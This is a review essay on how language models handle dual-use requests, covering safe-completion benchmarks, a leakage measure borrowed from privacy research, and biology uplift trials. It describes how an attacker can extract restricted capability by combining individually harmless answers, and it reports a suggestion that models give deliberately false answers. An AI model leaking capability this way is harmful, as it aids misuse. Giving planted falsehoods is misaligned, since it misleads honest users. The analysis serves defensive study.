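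*DUAL-Bench* (2025) reports similar fragility in models that handle images as well as text. Some smaller models that managed safe completion at first did much worse after minor changes to the input. Safe completion was rare overall, with the GPT-5 family achieving the highest rate, averaging 7.9%. The rates are low partly because DUAL-Bench's ideal reply must carry out the harmless part of a task and explicitly warn about harmful content in the image, which is a stricter requirement than giving a safe and useful answer.

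### Missing the risk or failing to hold back

Uppaal and colleagues asked models to reconsider the dual-use requests they had answered unsafely. They counted the choice of an unrestricted answer as a *detection failure* and the choice of a constrained answer or a refusal as a *policy-execution failure*.

Both were common, and the mix varied widely between models. The mix did not track the overall rate of unsafe replies, so two models with the same safety score may need different fixes. Uppaal and colleagues think GPT-5.4's tendency to fail in execution is consistent with its safe-completion training, which taught it to recognise when an answer needs limits but did not make it apply them reliably.

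The test probably overstates how often models could identify requests that needed limits. Asking a model whether a request needs limits hints that it might. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge biology tasks instead of doing them, it rejected far more of the routine ones. Uppaal and colleagues also asked their question only about requests the model had already failed on, so a model that chose "constrained" for every request would appear to have perfect detection and poor execution. Asking about the benign requests in the same sets would have exposed such a model.

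GPT-5.4 may also judge that a request calls for a constrained answer and give a high-level overview, as it was trained to, but the grader labels the overview unsafe. The test then records a failure to hold back, even though the model did hold back. If OpenAI's policy allows that overview, any real help it gives an attacker is leakage. More than half of the high-level answers were graded unsafe, so some of the apparent execution failures are probably overviews that GPT-5.4 gave as trained. Checking its replies graded unsafe against OpenAI's own policy would show how many.

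Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found that safe-completion training made models safer on dual-use requests. This is compatible with the points above, because the improvement could have come largely from replies that changed the task.

### Is recasting the better method?

*Oyster-I* (2025) gives recasting some support. It describes a model that Alibaba trained to guide people towards a safe outcome instead of refusing. On Alibaba's own benchmark, the model answered 93.94% of high-risk questions safely, compared with 79.00% for GPT-5, and was only slightly less constructive (0.56 against 0.61). However, the benchmark concentrates on people who are distressed or misinformed, such as a parent considering an unproven remedy for a child. That parent may need an alternative, but an attacker will ignore it, so recasting helps against misuse only because the reply contains less about the original subject.

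Recasting can also go wrong when the new task is too close to the old one, because a smaller version of a dangerous task still teaches the dangerous part. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports experiments that altered a model's internal activity while it wrote, to push it towards offering alternatives. When asked for a program to attack a computer system, Llama 3.1 offered a toy version of the attack. Adding a push towards refusal stopped this, but the reply printed in the paper then did little more than refuse and offer to help with something else.

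Some benchmarks of safe completion don't distinguish partial answers from full ones. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on health questions that resemble harmful ones, including some about biological and chemical harm. They count both kinds of answer as safe completions. This suits their purpose, because they had filtered the questions to be harmless and wanted to find needless refusals, but a high score doesn't show whether partial answers leak hazardous capability.

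How well recasting works depends on whether there is a safer task that is still useful. In cybersecurity there often is, because someone who asks how to break into a system can learn how to protect it, although a specific fix may leak the flaw it repairs. In biology the safer alternatives are often less useful. A student curious about a dangerous virus might be happy to read about vaccines, but an answer to a safer question is little better than a refusal for a researcher who needs troubleshooting help.

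## Can answers that are each harmless add up to a harmful one?

Recasting a request can make one reply safer, but people can ask many questions and combine the replies. Privacy researchers have long known that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, describe an employer who is allowed to ask its health insurer how many employees have claimed for a certain condition. The answer is 416 before a new employee starts work and 417 afterwards. Neither number reveals much about anyone, but together they show that the new employee has the condition.

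A rule about single answers cannot prevent this unless it bans the question altogether, because both answers are of the same innocent kind. Glukhov and colleagues argue that AI models have the same problem. Most tests of a chatbot's safeguards check whether someone can make it produce a forbidden reply. Glukhov and colleagues call a person who attempts this a *security adversary*. An *inferential adversary* wants to find something out and doesn't care whether any of the replies is forbidden. Testing a model against such a person requires measuring how much closer the whole set of replies brings them to what they want to know.

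### Measuring what someone has learned

Glukhov and colleagues start with a question whose correct answer a malicious person should not have. They compare how much probability the person gives the correct answer before using the model (*p*₀) and afterwards (*p*₁). They define *impermissible information leakage* as

leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Leakage is measured in *nats* when the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose a burglar wants to know which of four lock models is easiest to open. At first the burglar has no idea and gives each model a probability of 0.25. After reading several general answers about how locks are made, the burglar gives the right model a probability of 0.70. The leakage is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.25), or about 0.72 nats.

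The logarithm alone would measure the change in belief, but it would treat any ninefold rise as equally serious. Multiplying by *p*₁ corrects this.

| Before | After | Logarithm alone | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |

Someone who is 90% sure of the right answer can act on it, while someone who gives it less than 1% will almost certainly act on a wrong one. Subtracting one probability from the other would also separate these two cases by a factor of 100. The logarithm has the advantage that the changes produced by successive answers add up, so it can be used to reason about long series of questions.

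The same answers can leak very different amounts to different people, as these invented figures show.

| Asker | Before | After | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Skilled person from another field | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

This fits the idea that a partial answer helps most when a skilled person lacks one piece of knowledge. It also means that how much an answer leaks depends on who is asking. Since the developer doesn't know who that is, Glukhov and colleagues take the worst case over a collection of possible askers.

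Many questions have more than one dangerous answer. There are many ways to write malware, for instance. The full definition therefore adds up the leakage over all the dangerous answers, and it ignores any increase in confidence in harmless ones. *Mutual information*, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, would count a model as leaky even if it had only convinced a burglar that the strongest lock was the weakest. Glukhov and colleagues consider that outcome acceptable.

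### Limiting the total

Suppose a developer makes sure that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from *k* answers then satisfies

total leakage ≤ *k*ε + dependence between answers

With a limit of 0.025 nats per answer and 20 answers, *k*ε is 0.5. The bound also needs the dependence term, which covers what answers reveal only in combination. For example, each of the insurer's two counts leaks almost nothing about the new employee, so *k*ε is close to zero, and nearly all the leakage comes from comparing them.

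Glukhov and colleagues note that the dependence term disappears under certain assumptions, for example if the harmful question has a single true answer and that answer fully determines the model's replies to the other questions. Such assumptions rarely hold for technical knowledge, because facts about a subject usually bear on one another. Any calculation that leaves out the dependence term, including the one below, therefore describes a favourable case for the developer.

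In other ways, the bound overstates the leak. A burglar who starts with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly can gain at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, by becoming certain. If each of 20 answers could leak 0.5 nats, the bound would be 10 nats, about seven times what there is to learn. Real answers overlap, so a fifth explanation of how a lock works adds little to the first four. The per-answer limit is also based on the most revealing question, asked by the person who would benefit most from the answer, while the great majority of questions people ask chatbots leak nothing.

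The theorem also assumes the questions are fixed in advance, whereas people usually read one answer before choosing the next question. Steinke and Ullman show that this matters for privacy guarantees that rely on assumptions about an attacker's beliefs. The first answer changes those beliefs, so the assumptions may no longer hold by the second question. Glukhov and colleagues' limit depends on a chosen set of starting beliefs. To cover people who adapt their questions, that set would probably have to include every state of knowledge they could reach while asking.

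Reducing the leakage per answer slows a determined attacker but doesn't stop them. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) finds that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information leaked per query, so halving the leakage doubles the queries needed.

### A defence that stays silent at random

To show that a developer could meet such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt *randomised response*, a survey technique for asking embarrassing questions. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes a version with two coins. The respondent flips the first coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips the second coin and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" three quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is no will say it a quarter of the time. No single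 reply proves much, but with enough replies the researcher can estimate how many people's true answer is yes.

The chatbot version never gives a false answer. It passes on the model's real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing, where

*t* = ε / (leakage of the worst possible answer)

If the worst answer leaks no more than ε, the limit per answer, the model can always reply. Suppose instead that the worst answer leaks 0.5 nats and the developer will tolerate a total leak of 0.5 nats over 20 independent answers. Then ε is 0.5/20 = 0.025 nats, so the model can reply only 5% of the time (*t* = 0.025/0.5 = 0.05).

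The silence has to be random because if the model were silent only on dangerous questions, that would give the asker a clue. Dwork raises the same problem with databases that check each query against a user's earlier ones, since a refusal can itself reveal information.

Even this severe defence only works on average. People who asked the worst possible question 20 times would average one real answer each. About 36% would get none, and about 26% would get two or more, which could exceed the whole allowance.

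Partial answers would let the model reply much more often. If leaving out operational detail cut the worst answer's leakage from 0.5 to 0.05 nats, the model could reply half the time, and at 0.025 nats it could reply every time. But the benefit shrinks as people ask more questions. Over 200 answers, a model whose worst answer leaks 0.05 nats could again reply only 5% of the time. A developer would also need to count the answers each person receives, which requires recognising the same person across conversations.

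Few people would use a chatbot that ignored 95% of questions, and Glukhov and colleagues present the defence as an illustration. A developer could apply it only to subjects near a serious hazard. Someone would then have to decide which questions are relevant to the hazard, and that decision is unreliable because the pieces may look unrelated until someone combines them.

### What honest users lose

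If the model stays silent at random and replies only 5% of the time, it is 5% as useful to honest people as before. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a broader result that applies to any defence meeting the limit.

An honest user, like the attacker, wants to learn something from the reply, and can learn at most ε plus an allowance. The allowance grows when the honest user's question differs from the attacker's, or when the reply makes the attacker more confident of something harmless.

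A student asking how scientists discovered vaccines can therefore learn a lot, because an attacker would gain little from the same reply. But a vaccine researcher can learn almost nothing if they need exactly the fact the attacker needs. This gives a formal reason why recasting the task works for some requests and not others.

The trade-off between safety and usefulness is thus severe for some requests and mild for others. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling an AI that advises an attacker and a defender. An AI that lacks situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of the circumstances in which someone is using it) can help the defender as much as possible only by also doing as much harm as possible. But in some cases the AI can choose what to reveal so that it helps the defender fully and the attacker not at all.

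A patch for a program that only its author uses comes close to this ideal case, unlike a patch for an unreported flaw in a popular browser.

### How far does the comparison with privacy go?

Glukhov and colleagues hope AI safety will develop as data privacy did. Organisations once tried to protect people by deleting names from their records, much as developers now try to delete dangerous content from AI replies. Researchers identified people anyway by combining the remaining details with other sources. This led to *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what a database reveals. Formally, if two databases differ only in one person's record, the probability of any given output may differ by at most a factor of *e*^ε.

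In practice, the database adds a little random noise to each answer. In Steinke and Ullman's example, the insurer might report 420 the first time and 415 the second. Both figures are close enough for planning, but the employer can no longer tell whether the new employee has the condition.

As with leakage, the limits add up. Steinke (2022), in *Composition Basics*, proves that several differentially private answers together satisfy a limit equal to the sum of their separate limits. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total to a sum of money that the designer has to divide among the parts of a system. Giving one part a larger share makes it more accurate and leaves less for the others. A chatbot with a leakage budget would likewise have to choose which of a person's questions to answer well.

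*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless outputs carry some information about secrets in its instructions or memory, even when the model correctly refuses to reveal them. An AI system trained to extract such secrets recovered entire Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper suggests that training and output filters may not be enough to prevent such leaks and that developers may need mathematical guarantees. However, an attacker could not have looked up these private numbers or worked them out from a textbook, whereas much hazardous knowledge is already partly public.

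A more basic difference is that differential privacy protects facts about individuals and deliberately leaves general facts unprotected. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, imagines a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy does not prevent this harm, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without Mary's data. The biological knowledge that safety policies try to withhold is far more like the finding about smoking than like Mary's medical record.

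This also explains why safety reduces a chatbot's usefulness much more than a database's. The noise needed to hide one person in a database doesn't grow with the number of people, so it becomes negligible when the database is large. An error of four in a count of 416, for example, hardly matters. But a chatbot asked which of four locks is easiest to open can't give a slightly wrong answer. It can only withhold the answer or give a false one, and neither helps an honest locksmith.

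Privacy researchers can also set a tighter limit on total privacy loss because the worst case is rare. In an example of Steinke's, 20 noisy answers reveal the most only when all 20 random errors fall in the same direction, which happens about once in a million times. If the designer accepts a small chance of exceeding the limit, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers when there are many of them. For 1,000 answers with a limit of 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total of 100, but accepting a one-in-a-million chance of failure lowers it to about 22. The total is lower because random errors partly cancel out. A developer could not count on the same reduction for correct facts about a pathogen, which don't cancel out.

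#### An idea that privacy researchers gave up

Glukhov and colleagues compare what someone believes before and after using the model. Privacy researchers began with almost the same idea and later abandoned it. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without the database. A chatbot held to this standard would give zero uplift to someone trying to learn a dangerous fact.

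Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet a natural version of this goal, because of what people may already know from elsewhere. In Dwork's example, someone has heard that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Turing's height from a table of average heights that would be harmless in anyone else's hands.

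Differential privacy avoids the problem by changing the comparison. It measures how much difference it makes whether one person's data are in the database, rather than what an attacker learns from it. AI developers can't make the same change, because removing a single record wouldn't remove a general fact about locks or viruses. Glukhov and colleagues therefore have good reason to return to comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after seeing the answers. But they also inherit the difficulty that made privacy researchers give up that comparison, and their proof that safety limits what honest users can learn is one form of it.

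Even where the mathematics works, applying it is hard. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several common pitfalls in putting differential privacy into practice. A leakage limit for chatbots would be even harder to apply, because a developer cannot list the beliefs of everyone who might want to do harm the way they can count the rows in a database.

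### Evidence from hard biology questions

The theory shows that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, but it takes experiments to show whether they do in practice. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using hard biology questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer. A weaker model did far better on these questions when it could use the answers that the safety-trained models, including GPT-5, gave to related harmless questions.

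This is stronger evidence than a count of unsafe replies because it compares success with and without the safer model's help. The GPT-5 result is especially relevant because OpenAI trained that model with safe completion.

Brown and colleagues' questions also improve on earlier ones. Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When Brown and colleagues gave one such set to two Claude models, the models answered more than 99.9% of the questions directly, so a user would not need to piece those answers together from harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions that a safety filter flagged, but a flag is weak evidence that a fact is dangerous.

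Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that passed three tests. Three strong models had to agree on the answer, a safety-trained model had to refuse the question, and weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. Only 50 biology questions remained.

Selecting hard questions makes the gain look larger than it would be on typical questions. Brown and colleagues used a small Qwen model both to help select the questions and as the baseline, so its score without help was bound to be low. They chose hard questions deliberately, since nobody gains from a strong model on a task that a weak one can already do, and they saw similar gains with other open-weight models as the weaker partner. Their result therefore shows that accumulation can provide uplift where free models fall short. Free models have improved a good deal since those tests, so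 the result doesn't show how often they still fall short.

The answer key is another weakness. Brown and colleagues treated agreement among the three strong models as a sign that an answer was correct, but models can share a mistake, and one of the three had also written the questions. A model that made the same mistake would gain marks for it.

It is also unclear whether all the related questions were innocuous. GPT-5 answered fewer than half of them, so its safeguards seem to have flagged many as risky. To show that individually harmless answers added up to a harmful one, someone would have to check that each answer GPT-5 gave complied with OpenAI's policy.

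### From right answers to real capability

A multiple-choice test shows whether someone can recognise the right answer, but the harm depends on what they can do with it. Brown and colleagues offer some evidence that their questions measure more than trivia. Across ten models, rankings on their questions had a correlation of 0.94 with rankings on other hard biology tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. But those other tests are also written exams. The staff of the Soviet anthrax plant had full written protocols, so they would have scored close to the maximum for leakage, yet they could not make the weapon at first.

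Tests that grade longer answers have a similar limitation. *BioDisclose* (2026) uses 24 scenarios written by experts and grades how much technical information a model discloses, on a scale from 0 to 3. It doesn't determine whether the information is correct or would work in a laboratory, so its scores don't measure what someone could achieve with it.

Mistakes add up too. If a task requires ten facts and each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35%. Since novices are least likely to spot wrong answers, combining answers probably helps skilled people most.

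A person also has to know what to ask. These tests supply the hard question and list the correct answer among the options, but in a real project, working out the question can be the hardest part. Brown and colleagues' result partly answers this objection. Their weaker model combined the answers by itself, so a would-be attacker could leave some of that work to a free program, but a stronger model had written the problem for it.

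In another respect, the theory understates the danger, because it measures the knowledge an attacker gains but not the work a model does for them. Brown and colleagues mention people who used language models throughout the process of applying for jobs under false identities. A well-written cover letter contains no forbidden fact, so its leakage is zero, but it still helps with the fraud. Models that act as agents can do much more work of this kind without teaching an attacker anything.

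#### Public sources add up as well

Whether accumulation matters depends on what *p*₀ stands for, since people can combine public sources too. The burglar who went from 0.25 to 0.70 gained 0.72 nats compared with knowing nothing. If the burglar would have reached 0.60 after an afternoon with a search engine, the chatbot contributed 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.60), or about 0.11 nats, which is 15% of the original figure.

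Brown and colleagues wanted harder questions because they found that web searches and open-weight models were enough to solve most older safety tests. But they chose the new questions based on what weaker models got wrong, so a person with a search engine and some time might still find many of the answers.

They also cite a real attack from January 2025, in which someone detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case shows that a violent person may ask a chatbot questions that each look harmless. It is poor evidence of uplift, since a search engine answers the fireworks question just as quickly.

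A chatbot's answer can still matter when related information is public. The table of average heights put only Turing at risk, and only because someone already knew how he compared with the average. Similarly, a general answer could be of little use to most people but very useful to someone who has found the rest of what they need in a library.

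## How much do limited answers help people in practice?

Measuring what someone could learn from a set of answers doesn't show what they could do with that knowledge. To test this, researchers give people a task, let some of them use a language model and compare the results. Most of the published trials are about biology, and most compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The trials mainly show how much a model can help when its answers are mostly unrestricted, because they weren't designed to test partial answers. They are still useful here because a partial answer will rarely help more than a full one.

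### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the most striking gain. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English, film and psychology, and they alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and the researchers assigned each to one of these two conditions, usually for a single task. People with models could consult o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several others side by side. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

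After statistical adjustment, people's accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models. The headline figure is a 4.16-fold gain, but those percentages imply a gain of about 3.4-fold. The headline figure is probably a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), because Zhang and colleagues give its margin of error as an odds-ratio interval, from 2.63 to 6.87. The gain is large on either measure, but people using some of the best models of mid-2025 still got more than four in five answers wrong.

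The results varied a good deal between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison therefore shows only that novices with several chatbots and more time can outscore unaided experts on a written test. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone and the novices using them scored 25.3%, so the novices' scores may reflect the models'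 abilities more than what the novices learned.

The long design task is the exception. The researchers gave everyone the published paper behind the task, and access to models made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped most with finding the right paper. If so, an answer that leaves out steps and quantities could still provide much of the benefit by naming the paper. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

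Participants' ratings and their written work support different conclusions about how much a partial answer helps. Participants most often rated conceptual explanations as the most useful help (35%), followed by finding information (25%), and only 12% chose spotting errors. A partial answer keeps the explanation, so by this measure it would keep much of the value. But in their written work, people with models corrected major mistakes 37 percentage points more often, while they did about as much explaining and research of their own as before. Zhang and colleagues think error correction may account for more of the gain. OpenAI's biology policy withholds much of that kind of help, so by this measure a partial answer would lose most of the value. The 37-point figure is very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 67 points, so I would not use it to settle the question.

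### Did the safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and they conclude that current safety techniques hardly hinder dangerous use. The researchers asked participants for a paragraph of reflections after each task, with suggested questions that did not mention safeguards, and used a language model to search the replies for complaints about refusals. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, describes the result as nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers", which is too strong because the 89.6% includes everyone who didn't raise the subject.

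The paper does not give safety settings for each model. Its wording implies that the usual safeguards were on, and two of the four models the researchers tested alone on the long virology task refused most or all of it. But participants reached the models through a research platform, which may have lacked some of the filters in the public apps. The models also differed in how their developers had trained them to handle risky requests, and the accuracy figures combine results from all the models. The trial therefore seems to measure mostly full answers, with some refusals, and cannot isolate the effect of partial answers.

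*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, argues that only the long virology task was likely to trigger safeguards, so the lack of friction on the other tasks is unsurprising. This was probably fair in 2025 but would be less so now, because OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6 Astra block some help with virology troubleshooting, which one of the trial's main tests requires. Repeating the trial with today's public models would come much closer to testing partial answers.

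The post also objects that the scores were low, that all the tasks were done on computers and that the one sensitive task gave the noisiest results. The objection about low scores is the weakest, since experts scored only 22% to 33% on the three hardest tests with published expert scores. The objection about computer-based tasks is more serious, because nobody in the trial had to make anything work in practice.

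### Planning an attack on paper

Some trials ask people to plan an attack instead of answering questions. In an early trial by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model from the summer of 2023. The models made no significant difference to how workable the plans were, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

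OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, now mainly of historical interest, involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Later models helped people more. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection. In 2026, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning task when they used a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, although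 even the best plans were not fully workable.

Gupta and colleagues ran a larger trial at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Their participants had at most some college-level science education. One group used a search engine, another used a model from the start, and a third used a search engine on the first day and a model on the second. This design let them measure how much a model helps people write a plan separately from how much it helps them improve one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

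Some of the model-assisted plans were rated equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. An answer can therefore look expert without giving a confirmed advantage over a search engine, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that grade how dangerous a reply looks. The chemistry result is especially valuable because so little else is public, but failing to confirm uplift does not rule it out. The trial also assessed a model before release, so it does not describe the answers that customers get.

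Researchers can also compare a model with a rival. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Each could use only Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3, without knowing which. This comparison suits a company deciding whether a release adds to existing risk. It cannot show uplift over web search, because no group had web search. Reflection also acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistically significant results.

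### In the laboratory

A plan that impresses a grader may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest test of this, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked four hours a day on five tasks, without anyone teaching them the techniques. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. About half the participants had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

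Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

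The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the central tasks. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The observed rates were much lower, which gave the trial a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

By contrast, a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found more success among people with AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After two attempts, the paper gives totals of four and three, but its description of the second attempts implies only two for the internet group. The groups differed by only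 one or two people, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

Active Site's result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' large gain. On Active Site's three central tasks, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an uncertainty interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Zhang and colleagues' interval starts at 2.63. Their figure is a ratio of odds rather than rates, but the two ratios are close when success is rare, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

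The gap is partly due to how the studies measured success. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while Active Site's main measure required success at three difficult tasks. Active Site also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the model group than in the comparison group completed the step. The models apparently helped people start and make further progress, but did not help many more of them finish.

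Active Site's models ran without safety classifiers and the tasks were harmless, so the models probably withheld little. If nearly unrestricted help did so little for novices, partial answers from the same models would probably have done even less. This conclusion doesn't apply to cybersecurity, and it may not apply to newer models.

### Was it their hands or the advice?

The obvious explanation for Active Site's result is that written help cannot replace practical skill. This is consistent with the finding that people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and with Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the Soviet anthrax plant.

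Researchers from SecureBio and RAND found another explanation when they reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One of the central tasks began with choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 people in the model group had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as passing the first step. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, a success rate of 21%, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the laboratory work. Among the 29, the success rate was 41%, roughly double the original figure.

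The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with good advice, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Using it to measure uplift would require the same recount for the internet group.

The finding matters for partial answers because the choice of materials and method is operational detail, which a safety policy would withhold for a dangerous virus. In 2025, a model's advice on these choices was often bad, so withholding it would often have done little to hinder an attacker. Withholding the same detail from a 2026 model's answers prevents more harm because the advice is more likely to work.

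Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers may deter misuse better than refusals do, because people recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. Active Site's participants did lose time to bad advice, but they were honest volunteers. Deliberate errors would mislead honest researchers in the same way whenever a model wrongly flagged them as malicious.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, another group at SecureBio, think that people overrate practical skill as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

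Active Site's results partly support this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for people without a mentor. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the central tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and roughly 150 hours to use it. Jia and colleagues also point to the thousands of students who learn laboratory skills every year, but most students have teachers. A lack of practical skill seems to be a serious obstacle over eight weeks, but it is unknown how much it would hinder someone who kept trying for a year.

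Both laboratory trials recruited only novices, so the evidence leaves out skilled people from neighbouring fields, whom partial answers are most likely to help.

### The Las Vegas explosion

Volunteers in a trial may not behave like people who intend harm, which is one reason the January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas attracted so much attention. The attacker, a serving US Army soldier, had asked ChatGPT some ordinary-looking questions beforehand. He died at the scene, and seven other people had minor injuries. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activities.

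Nobody can know what he would have done with only a search engine, so the case does not show that the answers made the attack possible or more harmful. He had special forces training, so he may have needed little help. The information was publicly available, but a chatbot might still have saved him time, so uplift cannot be ruled out. The case also does not show how well safe completion works, because it happened seven months before OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5.

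### A trial with three groups

A trial would have to compare search alone, limited answers and full answers to measure leakage. No published trial seems to have done this with models trained to give partial answers. The closest is a 2024 Anthropic trial that Gupta and colleagues list among earlier work. It had 30 experts in three groups of roughly ten, and it tested both the ordinary Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful. It found no significant uplift, but it could have detected only a very large difference with groups that small. The ordinary Claude 3 also predates safe completion, so it may have refused where a newer model would give an overview.

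A new trial could use a harmless task that resembles a restricted one, as Active Site did. The first group would have only a search engine. The second would also have a model set up to treat the task as restricted, because it would normally answer harmless questions in full. The third would have the search engine and the same model without the restriction. Reviewers would need to check that the model's answers to the second group followed the policy for restricted tasks.

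Leakage is the success rate with limited answers minus the success rate with search. The uplift prevented by withholding detail is the success rate with full answers minus the rate with limited answers. Suppose people succeeded 20% of the time with search, 26% with limited answers and 50% with full answers. Limited answers would then leak six percentage points, a fifth of the 30-point uplift from full answers.

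| Result | Implication for that task and those people |
|---|---|
| All three rates about equal | Full answers add little to search, so withholding detail prevents little |
| *l* close to *s*, *f* higher | Withholding detail works |
| *l* between *s* and *f* | Partial answers leak some capability, and withholding detail prevents the rest |
| *l* close to *f*, both above *s* | The overview was what people needed, so withholding detail barely helps |
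| *l* below *s* | Limited answers distract people from better sources |

The last result is more plausible than it looks, because people with models in Active Site's trial ran fewer internet searches, so a model that withheld the important part could leave them worse off. Limited answers might even help more than full ones in some cases, since participants at Los Alamos complained that o1's long, detailed replies slowed them down.

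The trial should include skilled people from neighbouring fields as well as novices, and analyse them separately, because an average could hide leakage to the smaller group. It should also let people ask many questions, to measure how much partial answers help when combined. A version with agents would also be worth running, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software which lets a model plan and use tools can enable help that the model would otherwise restrict.

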